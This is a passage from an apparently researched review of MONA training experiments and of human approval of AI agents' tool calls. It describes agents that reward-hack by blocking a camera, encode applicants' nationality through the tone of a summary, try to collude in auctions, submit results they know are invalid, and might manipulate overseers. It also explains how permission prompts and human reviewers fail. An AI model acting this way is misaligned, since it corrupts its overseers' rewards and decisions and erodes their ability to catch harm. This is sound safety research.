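Here $V_k(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from position $s$ over the next $k$ steps, and $s'$ is the next position. The calculation starts with all values at zero. One update gives MONA, and 50 updates cover the whole episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers could therefore try every horizon in between, which would have been very difficult with a language model at the time.

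The approval came from a simulated overseer. The team first used a correct reward, which the agent never received, to calculate a policy that pushes in exactly one box. The approval for an action was the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help this policy push in its one box, so the action gets no extra approval.

With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. At longer horizons, it began to hack from the starting positions where hacking brings reward soonest, and eventually from all of them.

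The researchers then imitated an overseer with poor foresight by adding random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to finish the task. A longer horizon compensated for these errors, but if it was too long, the agent discovered the hack. The safe range lay between these extremes, and Lindner gave Filan a rough example of five to 15 steps. He explained that noise narrows this range mainly by raising its lower end, because an agent with a worse overseer must look further ahead to do the task well, while the number of steps before the hack earns reward hardly changes.

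Other variations fit this account:

- **More elaborate hacks.** In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.
- **Larger grids.** Both the intended behaviour and the hack took more steps, and the overall pattern stayed the same.
- **No approval at all.** The agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Bad advice was therefore worse than none in this respect.

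Lindner said the noise did much less damage than he had expected, but he also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer who makes random mistakes will seldom approve the setup for a hack, because such setups are specific and rare. But an overseer with a consistent blind spot might approve the same bad first step every time. The sweep did not include such errors.

### Starting from an agent that already hacks

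MONA might avoid hacks only because its agents never come across them. An agent rewarded early for sensible first steps spends more of its training exploring what follows from them, and Lindner said the team saw this effect in both the grid and language-model experiments. Farquhar and colleagues therefore separated what the agent explores from what training rewards.

The experiment used a small neural network and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. With ordinary training from scratch, the agent learned to hack the task by blocking the camera. With MONA, it learned to push in a single box, as intended. A further test started MONA training from a policy that hacked every time. In all three runs, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as it had needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

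That is good evidence that the change in incentives affects the agent's behaviour, at least in a grid environment. However, it doesn't show what happens when hacking and not hacking score equally, because the approval came from a policy that never hacks, and it favoured heading straight for the hole. If blocking the camera had scored just as well, MONA would have given the agent no incentive to stop doing it.

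### The auction that did not work

The team also tried a fourth environment with longer episodes, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for every item and earned the difference between that limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of each episode's auctions, so both could gain by taking turns to win at a very low price.

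The researchers expected ordinary training to discover this arrangement, and MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to settle into honest bidding. MONA did, but the ordinary agents also ended up bidding honestly. They tried various forms of collusion and earned more when they colluded, but never settled on any of them. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, which had two learning agents and much longer episodes. Since ordinary training never produced a stable hack, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents one. The result also illustrates that long hacks can be hard to learn even when they earn more reward.

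### How far the evidence reaches

The language-model experiments show that a short horizon can stop a model from learning a hack that it would otherwise learn from the same rewards. But the tasks had only two steps, so the short horizon removed just one delayed reward. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has far more ways to set up a later reward, and its overseer has to judge far more intermediate steps whose purpose may be unclear.

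The tasks also required little foresight from the overseer. In the loan task, the first-step score only penalised mentions of nationality and gave no credit for a useful summary. Filan asked why the MONA agent's summaries were still good enough to base decisions on. Lindner answered that each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He would expect worse decisions with a long application and a short summary, unless the overseer also rewarded relevance. The loan task therefore tests myopic optimisation fairly well but provides little evidence about non-myopic approval, which a long task would depend on.

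Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and newer models may find hacks that it did not and may be easier to train on long tasks. Lindner said the team first tried much more complex coding and multi-agent settings, but gave them up because the agents did not explore sensibly enough for reinforcement learning of any kind to work. He expected training in such settings to be much easier by 2025. He also conceded that nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment does. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

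### Reward hacking in agents with real tools

The Reward Hacking Benchmark tests models on work much closer to what agents do in practice. Thaman gave 13 models a command shell, a Python interpreter and access to files, and set them tasks such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. Runs that succeeded without cheating took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. Thaman did not train the models, so the benchmark cannot show whether MONA would help.

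Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced no exploits on the standard tasks, and four other models had exploit rates below 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 3.9% and 4.6%. OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. Every model had a higher rate on the harder tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising to 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero to 22.3%. The samples were small, and Thaman warns against reading much into differences between models with similar rates.

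Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each stage needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two stages and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. They rose sharply at five, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

Thaman attributes the jump at the fifth stage to how the work is checked. The agent can check its own work in the first four stages, but the fifth is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The jump is therefore not proof that longer tasks cause more hacking. Chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend at a lower level, with a mean exploit rate of 2.3% at length five against 8.1% for the main tasks, which suggests that length may matter somewhat in its own right. However, each model ran only five chains of each length, so an average of 8.1% over 13 models would be about five chains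 out of 65.

Chain length is also different from an optimisation horizon. The gridworld sweep varied the optimisation horizon and found more hacking as it grew. Thaman varied chain length, which is the amount of work an already trained agent had to do.

Two further results help show whether developers currently need a method like MONA. Restricting file access and checking intermediate results more strictly in the test environment cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of successful runs. Developers can make these changes without retraining, although Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit written justification. A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for these justifications, but the other 28% of exploits had none.

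A later benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (2026), planted shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and found a much higher rate of reward hacking, 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents. Prompting the agents to care about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The 57.1% rate is hard to compare with Thaman's because *BAITBENCH* planted its shortcuts.

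There appears to be no published test of MONA on agents that make many real tool calls. The only follow-up experiment seems to be *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which uses the gridworld again. Lindner told Filan that the follow-up he most wanted to see was a realistic demonstration. He suggested choosing a task for which people want the best possible agent and working out how best to apply MONA to it. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of each position, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. Because Go has an exact score, the experiment would measure how much MONA reduces performance, but it would not test whether MONA protects against a flawed reward.

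## How the overseer scores a step without seeing its outcome

An agent trained with MONA learns about the long-term effects of its actions only through its overseer's approval. In the loan task, that approval was just a penalty for mentioning nationality. In a task with hundreds of tool calls, the overseer would have to estimate the value of each call before anyone knew how the task would turn out. A short horizon alone does not make this estimate safe, because a score that draws on results can bring back multi-step hacks.

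### Why the score cannot wait for the result

Suppose the agent emails a colleague to ask whether the 2 p.m. meeting can move. The colleague's reply would show whether the email was a good idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use later rewards to judge the email, but MONA's overseer has to score it without knowing the reply.

The overseer could instead wait until the task ends and then score each call separately. The horizon would still be 1, but the agent would again have an incentive to set up a hack. An overseer who is pleased with the finished calendar will tend to give a higher score to every call that led to it, including a deletion that made room.

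Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to score a step without seeing its outcome. A developer can write a rule by hand, collect ratings from people, train a reward model on those ratings, or have another AI model look for signs of good practice in each step. Because the scoring can happen offline, the overseer can take far longer than would be practical in live use, and could even commission a research project. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer scores it. This gives the agent no new reason to set up a later hack, but it makes single-step hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation can lead the overseer to score the action higher than it deserves.

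MONA does not discourage flattery, and giving up hindsight removes one proposed way to reduce it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a simulation of what the AI's response leads to. Farquhar and colleagues still consider foresight safer for very capable models, and would address single-step hacks with other methods, such as better tools for overseers.

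### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the score, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect scores that depend more on outcomes to produce higher measured rewards, but also strategies that people find harder to understand. The examples below use the calendar task with the flawed scoring program, which gives one point for any 2 p.m. session without a clash.

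1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves a call if it would help them do so. Listing the day's events would help. Deleting a colleague's meeting would not, because the overseer would choose another hour. This is one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, since the agent gets no credit for starting a plan that the overseer could not complete.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the call will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. The overseer only has to understand why the call helps, which is often easier than producing the plan. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate research proposals than to come up with them. The MONA team expects this construction to be the right one in many cases.
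3. The overseer delegates either kind of prediction to a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. The agent can then learn plans that the predictor understands and the overseer does not. In exchange, the overseer has to worry about whether the predictor is judging what the overseer cares about.
4. The overseer actually completes the task, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and uses the resulting reward as approval. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not hacks they might complete by accident. After the deletion, an overseer who finds 2 p.m. free may innocently book it. The program gives its point, and the deletion gets high approval.
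5. The agent completes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the call by the simulated result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives would be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one gives some protection, because the agent gains nothing by exploiting features of the world that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated calendar has no colleagues who can reply, for example, the agent has no reason to learn to pressure them. A developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.
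6. The agent completes the task for real, and the overseer calculates the approval from the rewards it collects. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit.

The equivalence in the sixth case follows directly from the objective. If the approval for step $i$ is the discounted sum of later rewards,

$$r_i^A = \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T,$$

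then adding it to the instantaneous reward gives the full return that ordinary training maximises. A horizon of 1 changes nothing, because the approval already contains the later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues classify their main experiments under the second construction, though the simulated overseer in the gridworld is closer to the first. This overseer's exact forecasts were safe because the researchers calculated them from the correct reward and assumed a policy that never exploits a blocked camera. A developer who had the correct reward for a real task would need MONA much less.

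### When a frozen model finishes the task

To test an approval based on outcomes, Farquhar and colleagues returned to the loan task. The agent wrote its summary as before. A frozen model, which did not learn during the experiment, then read the summary and accepted or rejected the application. The reward for this decision became the approval for the summary:

$$r^A(s_1, a_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[r_2 \mid a_1\right].$$

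Here $a_1$ is the summary, $\mu$ is the frozen model's policy, and $r_2$ is the reward for its decision.

This setup gives the agent no reason to leave itself hidden messages, because the summary gets no credit for anything the agent itself does later. The agent still quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model began to decide by nationality. Swapping the nationality in each application, as in the main experiment, confirmed this.

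The hack returned because the agent could still raise its score by influencing a later decision. The summary affects the frozen model's decision, which determines the reward, and that reward is used as the approval. Freezing the model prevents it from learning to cooperate with the agent, but the agent can still learn to influence its decision.

The authors call this a return of multi-step hacking. The reward does require both a slanted summary and a decision based on it, but the agent being trained produces only the summary. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues call a similar strategy from early in ordinary training a "single-step" hack. Under either name, training with a horizon of 1 rewarded the agent for setting up a biased decision. A test on one short task shows that this failure can happen but not how common it would be.

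### Prediction markets and misled overseers

Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets as a possible source of approval, but they also warn about them. Suppose the overseer in the loan task uses a market to predict the agent's reward. Traders may notice that the tone of a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. They don't have to mention that the agent would earn it in an unintended way. An overseer relying on their prediction would approve the slanted summary without knowing why it would score well. In a later post, the team said more firmly that the overseer cannot use a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, and then rate whether they like the predicted outcome.

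A ban on observing outcomes is therefore not enough, since an accurate forecast of a flawed reward brings back the same hacks.

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that an overseer's own imagination could cause the same problem. Filan put a version of Ngo's example to Lindner. An AI writes a book, and the overseer judges its first paragraph by imagining the rest of the book, which includes propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer approves the paragraph, either because the propaganda has fooled them or because they notice only that the book will sell well. The agent has then earned approval for the first step of a manipulative plan, even though no later reward counted towards that step.

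Ngo doubted that overseers could avoid this manipulation by making vaguer forecasts. He argued that forecasts detailed enough to train a highly capable agent on difficult tasks would probably also be detailed enough to mislead the person making them.

Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but he thought training was much less likely to find it. In his view, Ngo's argument starts with a model that already plans to manipulate its overseer. But training changes a model gradually. Each small change has to score well when the agent tries it, and the first steps of a hack will usually look strange.

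Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story in which small changes are enough. An agent that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it and approving of it, so they approve the agent's action now. Each slightly stronger version then earns a slightly higher score. Lindner could not say why this wouldn't work in the story. He said the overseer was letting the future reward influence the approval, and that the question was how likely this was. He also suggested that foresight offers some protection even here, because someone who foresees approving of a chemical may become suspicious before taking it, rather than rating it only afterwards.

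Filan noted that a problem arises only when the overseer foresees the high reward but not what is wrong with how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this would be uncommon when a person simply thinks a step through, but he agreed that a prediction market could cause it.

In Filan's next example, which is closer to what tool-using agents do, the agent hands a job to another program or to a company. The overseer can tell that the program will pursue its target effectively, but cannot predict how. An overseer who approves because the target sounds right has again rewarded a predicted outcome without understanding how the program will reach it. Filan argued that a rule against delegating to such programs would be hard to apply because even asking a friend for help is a little like setting one up. Lindner agreed that the approval signal has to avoid such cases and said the team had no general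 solution.

Both sides argued about likelihood, but neither had measured how often overseers make such mistakes. The frozen-model test supports part of Ngo's concern, because the agent quickly exploited a score that depended on a later decision. The test does not show that a person who imagines the future would be equally easy to exploit.

### Approval learned from examples

People could not score every step of a large training run, so developers would probably train a model to give the approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), independent researcher Nathan Heath tried this on the gridworld.

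Heath first looked at the MONA team's released results. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training with exact approval, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath read these rates from the stored data without repeating the neural-network training, so they confirm what the original runs recorded but are not an independent replication.

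For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves sampled from many trajectories. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between them:

$$r^A = p_{\text{intended}} - p_{\text{hack}}.$$

In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and did neither in the other 88% or so. The run used 512 examples for the classifiers, 1,536 training steps for the agent and a horizon of 1. Across the experiments, training budgets ranged from 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Most results came from a single run.

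Heath says the result is consistent with an agent that needed more training, but also that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Comparing it with the agent that reached 99.9% can't show which explanation is right, because that agent trained for roughly 650 times as many steps. The absence of hacking isn't very reassuring either, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two.

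Longer training would settle some of this, but the method is also limited because someone has to identify examples of hacking to train the second classifier. That is easy in a gridworld with a known hack. However, MONA is attractive mainly because it could prevent hacks that the overseer does not recognise.

### How approval differs from process supervision

Researchers were scoring individual steps before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues credit Uesato and colleagues with proposing process supervision in 2022, in work on math word problems. Lightman and colleagues developed it further in 2023 with PRM800K, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a set of human labels for whether steps in solutions to math problems are correct.

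Lindner told Filan that the MONA project began as a study of process supervision. Some researchers had used that term for what the team later called MONA, but its meaning shifted. People who train reasoning models with process supervision now typically reward individual steps but still optimise the sum of the rewards.

MONA adds two restrictions, the short horizon and the ban on outcome-based approval. The loan experiments show what happened when the researchers removed either one:

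| Training method | Source of the summary's score | Does the decision reward also count towards the summary? | Did nationality influence decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision with ordinary training | A monitor reads the summary | Yes | Yes |
| MONA | A monitor reads the summary | No | No |
| Short horizon with outcome-based approval | The reward for a frozen model's decision | Only through the approval | Yes |

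### Where step scorers get their labels

Step scores have become more important as agents take on longer tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. Researchers have responded by creating more feedback for individual steps, much of it from process reward models, which are trained to score intermediate steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes tool calls and dialogue turns among the steps these models score.

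These models need training labels. People can provide them, but labelling every step is slow and expensive. A common alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, starts from a given step and has a model complete the task several times. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes two ways to turn the results into a label. If $z_k$ is 1 when continuation $k$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then with $K$ continuations

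$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k z_k.$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

Suppose that in the calendar task, six of ten continuations earn the flawed program's point after the agent lists the day's events, and all ten earn it after the agent deletes the 2 p.m. meeting. The soft labels would be 0.6 and 1, which would train the scorer to prefer the deletion. The hard label would be 1 for both calls, which would not train the scorer to prefer either one.

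This is essentially the procedure that failed in the frozen-model test, where another model completed the task and its result became the score. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA, and one of the methods they cite is Math-Shepherd, a 2024 system that labels mathematical steps automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that Math-Shepherd's labels don't require a person to judge each step but still depend on the final answer.

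Monte Carlo labels can be inaccurate even when the final check is perfect. A model may recover from a mistake and still succeed, which gives the mistaken step a good label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that these labels correlate poorly with human labels, regardless of how capable the model is or how many continuations the researchers sample.

Some newer methods learn to score steps from outcomes, without being trained on step labels. PRIME, another system covered in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating its reward model as the agent trains. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a complete attempt, reasons about it, labels every step and predicts whether the attempt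 succeeded. The model earns a reward only if its prediction is correct. Checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, so training should also improve its checking.

The authors derive a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side measures how much information the reasoning $Z$ contains about the correct step labels $Y$ beyond what is in the model's initial representation $R$. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before the model reasons. The second term depends on the error rate $P_e$ and is small when the model's predictions are usually right. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the correctness of every step were known.

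In mathematics the last term is usually small, because correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer. With 3,200 labelled attempts, Fan and colleagues raised one model's score on a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The improvement on agent tasks was smaller, perhaps partly because steps and outcomes are less closely connected in those tasks. Three models became 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points better at finding the first error, reaching averages of 45.0% to 49.1%.

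Reward hacking weakens that connection further, because a bad step leads to a recorded success. A scorer trained on such successes may learn to overlook the bad step or even favour it. The scorer Fan and colleagues trained also reads the whole attempt before it labels any step, so its scores, unlike MONA's approval, can reflect what happened after the step.

Outcome labels are popular mainly because they take little work to produce. One automatic check can label a whole trajectory, while a human reviewer has to examine each step. Training on outcomes can also reward useful steps that no reviewer would have recognised, an advantage that MONA lacks by design.

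Some step scorers do not need outcomes. For cases where completing a task many times would be too costly, such as conversations with real users, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) has a language model judge the conversation so far:

$$r_t = J(y_{1:t}).$$

The judge $J$ scores step $t$ using everything up to that step and nothing after it. According to the paper, this takes fewer resources than running the task to the end but gives a noisier score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without step or outcome labels, using a language model's own probability estimates instead.

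Scores from such judges are closer to what MONA requires, although a developer would still have to train the agent with a short horizon. The judge would also have to estimate whether a step will help with the rest of the task, as non-myopic approval does. Many step scorers instead estimate whether the step is correct. In the test-driven development experiment, the trivial tests were correct but of little use for checking the program.

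## People approving each tool call

The simplest run-time reviewer is the person who set the task. The program around the model holds a tool call and asks that person whether to run it, so nothing dangerous should happen without their consent. But people approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in a large experiment by Anthropic.

### What a prompt shows and what the user can answer

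Most of the published data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of its documentation, the agent in manual mode stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The example prompt in Anthropic's guide to permissions shows a short description, "Run the test suite", the exact command, and a question asking whether to proceed. The user has four possible answers:

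- yes, this once
- yes, and don't ask again about commands that begin the same way
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews calls instead of the user
- no

Users can attach a comment when they approve or refuse a tool call. If they approve, the model receives the comment only after the action has run. If they refuse, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. Refusing without a comment ends the agent's turn. Refusing takes more effort than approving because the user has to either type an explanation or restart the work.

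Answering "don't ask again" creates a standing permission. For a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. The prompt offers a standing permission only when it can show everything the rule would allow.

Users can also write rules by hand, which can be much broader. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text. In the version-control program git, `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that discard or publish work. Rules can also block a command or require the user's approval, and a block overrides any permission. But rules match the text of a command rather than its effect, and Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command is not a security boundary around the program it names.

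Suppose the calendar agent worked this way. It could probably list the day's events without a prompt, just as Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without one. The user would approve the first booking or two, and might then allow all changes to the calendar to save time. After that, the agent could delete the 2 p.m. meeting without a prompt.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Manual approval was the usual starting mode in Claude Code until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on how well people review approval prompts.

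Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

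The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
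| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers therefore let through about 86% of the dangerous commands (their false-negative rate), and the check let through 11%. Testers also added little to the check, because they refused only about 5% of the commands that it missed. If either could have vetoed a command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the check alone.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

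Each tester saw only one planted command, so this fall comes from comparing different people at different points. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it did, the fall is good evidence of fatigue or habit. Otherwise, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Because each tester had only a single command to catch, the 13.6% also has more than one possible explanation. Everyone might notice about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might read every prompt while the others read none. More careful design might help in the first case, but in the second an organisation would do better to select its reviewers carefully.

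The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Developers would probably take more care with their own code. But the testers knew someone was watching, which should have made them more careful, and real users answer prompts for months rather than for one session.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the people or the check in this experiment. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

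Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the result in the post announcing that alternative as the default, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the gap is so wide that these limits seem unlikely to reverse it. The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and developers working on their own code would still stop only 54% if they refused four times as many. The 13.6% figure is not, however, a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

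### What approval rates leave out

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to the August post. In March, Anthropic put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one proposed command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The experiment is more informative than an approval rate because it included a planted command that people clearly should have refused.

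The 97% also excludes the many calls that no longer produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run any program it receives.

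The post does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about half did. Either way, many users have such permissions. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards turning the checks off entirely. An agent that asks for approval of more calls may therefore get less review, if its users respond by turning the prompts off.

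### Why people reject plans more often than actions

In plan mode, Claude Code researches a task and proposes a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

That may be right. A plan arrives at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language, while a command interrupts the user in the middle of something else. But a plan also contains many choices, and a user may dislike any of them. Suppose a user objects to each choice independently with a probability of 3%. The chance of rejecting a plan with 16 choices is then

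$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39.$$

A user who took no more care over each choice in a plan than over a single command could therefore produce the same gap.

The wording of the two dialogs also encourages different answers. The option to refuse a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so a user who rejects a plan may only want a second draft. People who ask for a plan have usually already decided to review it. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so its data cannot show whether people catch more harm when they review a plan.

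Approving a plan also doesn't amount to approving the calls that follow, because the agent may have to change course, as the calendar agent did when its first booking failed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers used shortcuts to keep up with their agents, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite another shortcut from the same interviews, which is treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

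### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Experienced users approve more calls automatically, which could mean that they are taking less care or that they are supervising in a different way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most data on this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

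Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, either by itself or because the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with better instincts for when to do so. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues offer some support for this interpretation, because the developers did much of their oversight outside the approval prompt. They set limits before starting, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

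The figures can also be read less favorably, since even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's work uninterrupted, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users interrupt the right turns. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic did not count how many.

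Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default setting pushed new users towards approving each action. Selection may also play a part. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start.

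*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who often use agents catch more mistakes. In a laboratory, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result.

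Self-reported experience with agents made no measurable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Participants also judged their own reviews poorly. In 79% of the cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience. It also tested how well people review finished code, which differs from approving a command or interrupting an agent. Still, it gives little reason to assume that people get better at overseeing agents just by using them a lot.

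For many harms, people may lose little protection if they intervene when needed instead of approving each call. A user who watches an agent misunderstand a task over 20 calls can stop it at the tenth. But stopping the agent after an irreversible call has run is too late, so someone has to review that call first. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample from its public programming interface, or about 8,000 of 998,481, were irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

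People are also less involved in more complex tasks. On the same interface, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications and tended to label calls as having human involvement when they had none, so both figures are upper bounds.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later experiment supports this. The case for relying on people to intervene instead is weaker, because Anthropic counted interruptions but did not measure how much harm they prevented.

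### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that the problem lies more in how developers build agents and how organisations use them than in individual carelessness.

The argument goes back to research on industrial automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the skills and follows the situation, and the less able the operator is to take over when the system fails. Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An operator who only watches loses situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening and what it implies, but still has to act quickly in the rare emergency.

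Mitchell and colleagues see several pressures acting at once on people who oversee AI agents. The user is trying to get a job done while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. As approval prompts become routine, people answer them quickly and out of habit, and don't easily switch to careful analysis when an unusual one appears. Over time, people who delegate a task may lose the expertise to judge it, or never acquire it.

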